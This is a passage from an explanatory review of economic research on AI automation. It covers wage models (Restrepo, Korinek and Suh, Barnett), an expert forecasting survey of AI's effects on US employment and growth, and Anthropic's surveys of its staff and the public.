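| Korinek and Suh | Grows as people save and invest | Yes, alongside machines | They fall to the return on capital |
| Barnett | Can outgrow factories and roads, and eventually land and energy | They could, but perhaps not for a living wage | They probably fall below subsistence within 100 years |

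Smith and Restrepo disagree about what happens to the value of computing power as it becomes plentiful. In one of Smith's examples, a fixed amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the computing power as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care, so the human sees the patient.

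Some readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most productive uses and makes its time more valuable. This argument holds if valuable uses grow as fast as the number of machines. In the invented economy, machines multiplied faster than valuable uses, and the value of a machine hour fell from $500 to $20.

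Restrepo expects computing power to keep some value but not to become ever more valuable. Suppose people did all the farming and machines did everything else. The amount of food would stay the same while the rest of the economy grew a thousandfold. Food would become so expensive that it would pay to move some computing power into farming. Restrepo shows that the same happens in all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing. People can still do this work alongside machines, but they earn only the value of the computing power they save:

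wage = A × c

Here c is the computing power needed to replace the worker, and A is the value of the output that one more unit of computing power adds. Over time A settles at a fixed level above zero, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Smith's rising wages would require A to keep rising. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, may stay entirely human, but it pays less than A × c, because firms would automate it if the wage were higher.

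Labor's share of income shrinks because the number of people is limited. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸, so the computers now equal between a thousand and a million brains. If computing power reached 10³⁰ operations per second, eight billion people would supply less than 1% of the total, even at the higher estimate for the brain.

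Zhu (2026) argues in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* that AI agents turn computing power into work, so the supply of computing power anchors the wage. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models firms that switch between AI and the workers it can replace until both cost the same. The AI industry can therefore set those workers' pay even if it employs few people.

### Are workers better off?

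Restrepo concludes that total wages would level off, but would still be higher than before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If competitive markets give them jobs outside the zone, those jobs must pay at least as much. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) similarly argues that trade lets Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

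As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if AI companies can outbid the zone for land or minerals it needs. In *Discussion*, their reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider gains for workers "much less assured". They mention rare earth minerals as a possible limit on growth, and warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. Smith also accepts the point about resources. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but they needed urban land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centers use.

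Korinek and Suh add the question of speed. They divide work into very small tasks and assume that machines can do all those below a certain complexity, which rises over time. At any task machines can do, a unit of capital is exactly as productive as a worker. Capital here includes computers, robots and factories, and people can build more of it by saving. With K units of capital and L workers, labor stays scarce as long as the share of tasks machines can do is below:

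K / (K + L)

With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Below it, people do only the tasks machines can't, and the wage is higher than the return on a unit of capital. Above it, there are too few such tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do tasks that machines can also do, and the wage falls to the return on capital. Wages can therefore collapse well before HLMI. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, they start to fall when machines can do about 83% of tasks and have lost about 85% of their value by the time the share reaches 91%.

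Building more capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely.
- Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the 20 years are over.
- Machines can do everything after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
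- Machines quickly take over most tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine as capital catches up.

Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, against 0.5 after full automation, a fall of almost two-thirds. The size of that fall means little as a forecast, since it depends on illustrative numbers. The model also leaves out the kind of comparative advantage in the invented economy, because machines are never twice as good at one automated task and ten times as good at another. (Korinek's newer work, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers only the years to 2030 and partial automation.)

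*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a different way for labor income to disappear. In this model, a job needs a person as long as it has at least one core task that machines can't do. Near full automation, the number of such jobs and total labor income shrink at the same rate, so most people could lose their jobs without average pay falling in the jobs that remain.

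### Wages below subsistence

Barnett's argument starts from diminishing returns. He treats AGI as extra labor and writes output as:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is labor, K is capital, W is land, and A now stands for technology. In a competitive market the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ. With invented values of 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c, wages fall by 84% if AI multiplies labor by 100 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 37%, and a 58% improvement in technology would cancel that loss.

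Judging by these figures, wages would crash quickly only if factories, roads and other equipment lagged far behind AI. Barnett thinks this could happen, since doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project, while the world's computing power doubles every few years. But he also expects AI to speed up construction and research, which could keep wages rising for many years. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

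The argument that wages eventually fall depends on innovation running out. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which seems physically impossible. Once technology stops improving, scarce land and energy push wages down as the number of AIs grows. Similarly, when Korinek and Suh modify their slowest scenario to include a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising indefinitely. In Barnett's equation, though, land has a weak effect when c is small, so how soon wages fall depends on how easily machines can find substitutes for land.

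In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. Machines don't need food, so a shortage of human workers would no longer raise wages. Barnett points out that comparative advantage doesn't stop wages from falling below subsistence, because it shows that people gain from trade but not that they gain enough to live on.

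Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to be much better off after full automation, because they could also live on other income, such as returns on investments. People with enough other income might turn down badly paid work. Employment could then end because nobody wanted the jobs, even if employers would still hire people at a low enough wage.

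### How scarce machines are now

The most capable AI will probably stay scarce for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier agents at once. Working 168 hours a week at human speed, these agents would replace about 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours, out of more than three billion workers worldwide. If each agent worked ten times as fast, they could do more work than all human workers combined. The same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

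Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that pace, machine time would fall from $500 an hour to $20 in about 15 months. But that figure is for matching an older model's performance on benchmarks in math, science and games. The newest models can stay expensive if demand exceeds supply, and a robot's motors don't get cheaper as fast as its software.

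Thompson and colleagues expect cost to delay automation for longer. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That is a much slower decline than Epoch AI's, although the two measure different things. Another of their examples is out of date. They used the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI then scored 16%, to suggest that some tasks would need vastly more computing power, but later models have scored well above that.

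### When no wage is low enough

People can be sure of undercutting machines only if hiring them costs nothing beyond their wages. Employers also pay for workspace, insurance, supervision and mistakes. In the invented economy, a person who cleans ten rooms an hour at $1 each brings in $10 an hour. If supervising and insuring the cleaner costs $12 an hour, the employer loses money even if the cleaner works for free.

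A human worker's price also has to make up for any extra time the customer spends. Forethought argues that rich people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a human driver even if it were free, because the ride uses up their time. Suppose a customer values an hour at $60, and a human accountant takes half an hour more of the customer's time than a machine would. To compete, the accountant would have to charge $30 less than the machine costs, so if the machine costs $5, the accountant would have to pay the customer $25.

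Forethought also suggests that full automation of labor may be impossible in principle, since a concert needs human performers. This is an objection to actual full automation but not to FAOL, whose definition ignores aspects of occupations where being human is intrinsically an advantage.

When using a machine for a task costs less than using even an unpaid worker, the machine is cheaper whatever wage is used for comparison. If that became true of every task, it would no longer matter that the survey's definition doesn't specify a wage, and people couldn't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay.

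## Economists' forecasts with AI capability held fixed

Economic models show what could happen to work once machines are good enough. To find out what informed people expect to happen, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran the survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They described a level of AI ability, told respondents to suppose that it arrives by 2030, and collected forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Most forecasts combine the question of how capable AI will become with the question of what will then happen to jobs, and this design separates them.

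### The groups and the scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

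Each respondent considered three scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Review research like a capable PhD student, do half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day, unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Do almost all five-day freelance coding jobs, wash dishes as fast as a person, drive a taxi anywhere people can | 47% |
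| Rapid | Surpass people in most cognitive and physical tasks, cut years of research to months or days, outdo all paralegals and customer service agents, assist in any home or factory | 14% |

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe "AI capabilities, not adoption", and that regulation, social norms or difficulties in fitting AI into organizations could delay its use. An ability counts only if AI has it as cheaply and reliably as "humans today". The word "today" largely settles which wages to compare machine costs with, which the definitions of HLMI and FAOL leave open. But machines only have to match people on cost and reliability, a weaker requirement than HLMI's.

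### Work in 2050

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects US labor force participation to fall from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050. An aging population would reduce it anyway, so Karger and colleagues used the slow scenario to estimate AI's share of the fall:

- In the rapid scenario, participation falls by 62 − 55 = 7 percentage points.
- In the slow scenario, it falls to 59.2%, or by 2.8 points.
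- The difference, 4.2 points, is the part they attribute to AI.

The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 and over, so 4.2 points is about 11 million of them. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs and call it roughly half of the fall, though 4.2 out of 7 is 60%. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress could differ from one with slow progress in other ways. About 93 of every 100 people who would be in the labor force in 2050 with slow progress would still be in it with rapid progress.

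The economists' other median forecasts also describe an economy in which most people still work.

| Measure | Recent value | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 62% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
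| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 40% | 62% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

(Total factor productivity is output per unit of labor and capital combined, so it rises when the same workers and machines produce more.)

Economists expect AI to spread slowly. Twenty years after AI has surpassed people in most tasks, they expect people to spend 38% of their work hours working without any help from generative AI.

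The economists also expect the mix of remaining jobs to change. In the rapid scenario, care and service work grows from 46% of the labor force to 57%, while skilled trades and industrial work shrink from 13% to 8%. Office and professional work stays at about 20%, which is surprising because AI outperforms every paralegal in this scenario.

### How well this measures the gap

This survey comes as close as any available to measuring the gap between what machines can do and what they actually do. Respondents to the HLMI and FAOL surveys are told to ignore adoption, and ordinary economic forecasts include each forecaster's own guess about AI. Here, all respondents assume the same AI capabilities and then forecast employment. Actual full automation would reduce employment to zero. Going from slow to rapid AI progress lowers forecast labor force participation from 59.2% to 55%, only 7% of the way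 to zero.

Not all of the remaining 93% is an adoption lag, because the rapid scenario falls short of HLMI. Machines surpass people in "most" tasks rather than every task, so some people would keep jobs that machines still couldn't do. But the scenario fixes AI's abilities only for 2030. AI could improve a great deal over the following twenty years, and might even reach HLMI, so the 2050 forecasts also depend on what each respondent expected after 2030. The 2030 forecasts avoid this problem, but they give participation at the beginning of the year, while the scenario only has to come true by the end of it.

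Participation is also an imperfect measure of employment, since it includes people looking for work, but this makes little difference here. Together, the economists' median forecasts for participation and unemployment imply that about 51.7% of adults would have jobs in the rapid scenario and 56.2% in the slow one. The gap is about 12 million people, compared with 11 million for participation alone.

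People leaving work by choice could matter more. The economists expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower labor force participation by two percentage points by 2030, almost half of the fall that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI by 2050. Some respondents thought rapid AI progress would make such a policy inevitable. People who stop working because they receive a basic income may not have lost their jobs to machines. Participation could also stay high after machines had taken over every present-day job, if people moved into new ones.

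Respondents may not have fully accepted the scenarios' assumptions about AI capability. According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from them usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The survey website also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The economists' forecasts range widely around the medians. Karger and colleagues also asked for each economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. In the rapid scenario, the 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 runs from just under 45% to about 65%, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of a rate below 45%. At 45%, the labor force would have about 46 million fewer people than at today's rate. Growth forecasts are similarly uncertain.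 The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% a year and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

Karger and colleagues then measured where this variation comes from. Let Y be participation in 2050, S the scenario and F the forecaster. The total variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, has three parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

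- The first part is each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario. It makes up 57% of the total.
- The second is disagreement between economists about what would happen in the same scenario. It makes up 40%.
- The third is the difference between scenarios. It makes up 4%.

Most of the third part is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will arrive. Disagreement between economists about which one will arrive accounts for only 0.2% of the total. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities, which is much too high for the same reason. The results for growth are similar, and Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI rather than how soon it will arrive. They contrast this with a 2025 review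 in which Cunningham concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

The economists don't actually agree about AI progress, though. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This hardly affects their forecasts of participation because they think the scenarios would have fairly similar results. If the rapid scenario has probability p and changes participation by d points compared with the other two combined, the variance between scenarios is:

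p(1 − p)d²

With p at 14% and d at 4 points, the variance between scenarios is about 1.9, out of a total of about 45. If the economists had expected a fall of 30 points instead, it would be about 108. With the variance within scenarios unchanged, differences between scenarios would then account for about 70% of the total. Capability's small share of the variance therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI would change employment only modestly.

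Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about capability. Two people who assume the rapid scenario can imagine different machines, one that barely meets the description and one that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios similarly.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff and the public

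Anthropic's surveys seem to point the other way. In August 2026 the company asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, as 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but not about the future. Sacher and colleagues report that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff said it could do 75% of their own working hours by then and employed adults said 28%. (The shares expecting at least 80% were over half and 5%.)

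Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Zhou's *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (2026) reports that the slopes of the two relationships were nearly identical. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, gives the expected unemployment rate in 2030 as over 12% for staff and 8% for the public. If those figures are right and both groups lie on the same line, people who expected AI to be able to do ten percentage points more of their work expected unemployment to be slightly less than one point higher. Even someone who expected AI to be able to do all of their work would then expect unemployment of only about 14%.

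These results mostly don't conflict with those of Karger and colleagues, because Karger and colleagues measured how much individuals disagree after assuming the same AI capability, while Anthropic compared the average relationship between two answers in two groups. That relationship can be the same in both groups even if people within each group disagree widely. For example, people who expect AI to do half their work might predict anything from 4% to 20% unemployment, both inside Anthropic and outside it.

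Where they overlap, both studies suggest that people close to AI and people further from it draw similar conclusions about employment from a given level of capability. Karger and colleagues combined their industry and policy respondents into one group of AI experts, whose median forecast for participation in the rapid scenario was 54%, one point below the economists'. The two groups agreed less about growth, which the AI experts expected to reach 5.3% a year by the late 2040s.

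The studies differ more in how much their groups disagree about capability. All of Karger's groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely, whereas Anthropic's staff were far more optimistic than the public. The difference may be because Anthropic surveyed people at a single leading AI company, at least six months later.

Anthropic's growth figures are less useful for settling the question because they are not the respondents' own forecasts. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, which implied US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median adult and 17.1% for the median staff member. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast was 2.4% a year for the five years to 2030. Using one model also gives everyone the same view of much of the economy, so the gap between 5.4% and 17.1% doesn't measure how far they disagree about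 it. According to 박정환, differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap. The time saved depends on both AI's abilities and how well workplaces use it, so this difference doesn't belong wholly to either side of the debate.

### Do economists underrate the scenario?

Some researchers expect far larger effects from AI that can do most work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports published forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes three scenarios by Anthropic's economists. In the most extreme, the US economy reaches $44.44 trillion in January 2030, 32% more than without AI. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect a smaller difference over a much longer time. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario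 imply an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% above their overall forecast.

Critics find it odd that economists expect productivity growth to rise by only about a percentage point in a scenario where AI can do years of research in days. AI that can automate both production and research could also make growth self-reinforcing, because higher output pays for more machines, which produce more goods and ideas. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

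The economists most often replied that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an aging population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Some thought that in the rapid scenario, social unrest or a mass exit from work could slow growth. When asked about labor force participation, they most often discussed jobs lost to AI, workers retraining, demographics and past trends.

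Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, argued at an event in September 2026 that the unautomated parts of the economy could limit growth. At the same event, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that firms have to reorganize their data and work before AI makes them much more productive, according to 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*.

Furman's point about unautomated work can't justify the forecasts by itself. Suppose machines take over a share s of the work behind every product at almost no cost, and the people who did it move to the remaining work. Output can then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If machines took over 80%, output could grow fivefold, or about 8% a year over twenty years, on top of other growth. A gain of only 25% corresponds to machines taking over an extra fifth of the work. The economists' forecasts therefore depend mainly on slow adoption.

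Slow adoption is plausible, since AT&T took 61 years to change over to automatic switching. But if it is the main reason participation is still 55% in the 2050 forecast, participation should keep falling after that as employers catch up with what machines can do. Karger and colleagues didn't ask about later years, so their respondents may expect much more automation in the end than the 2050 figure suggests.
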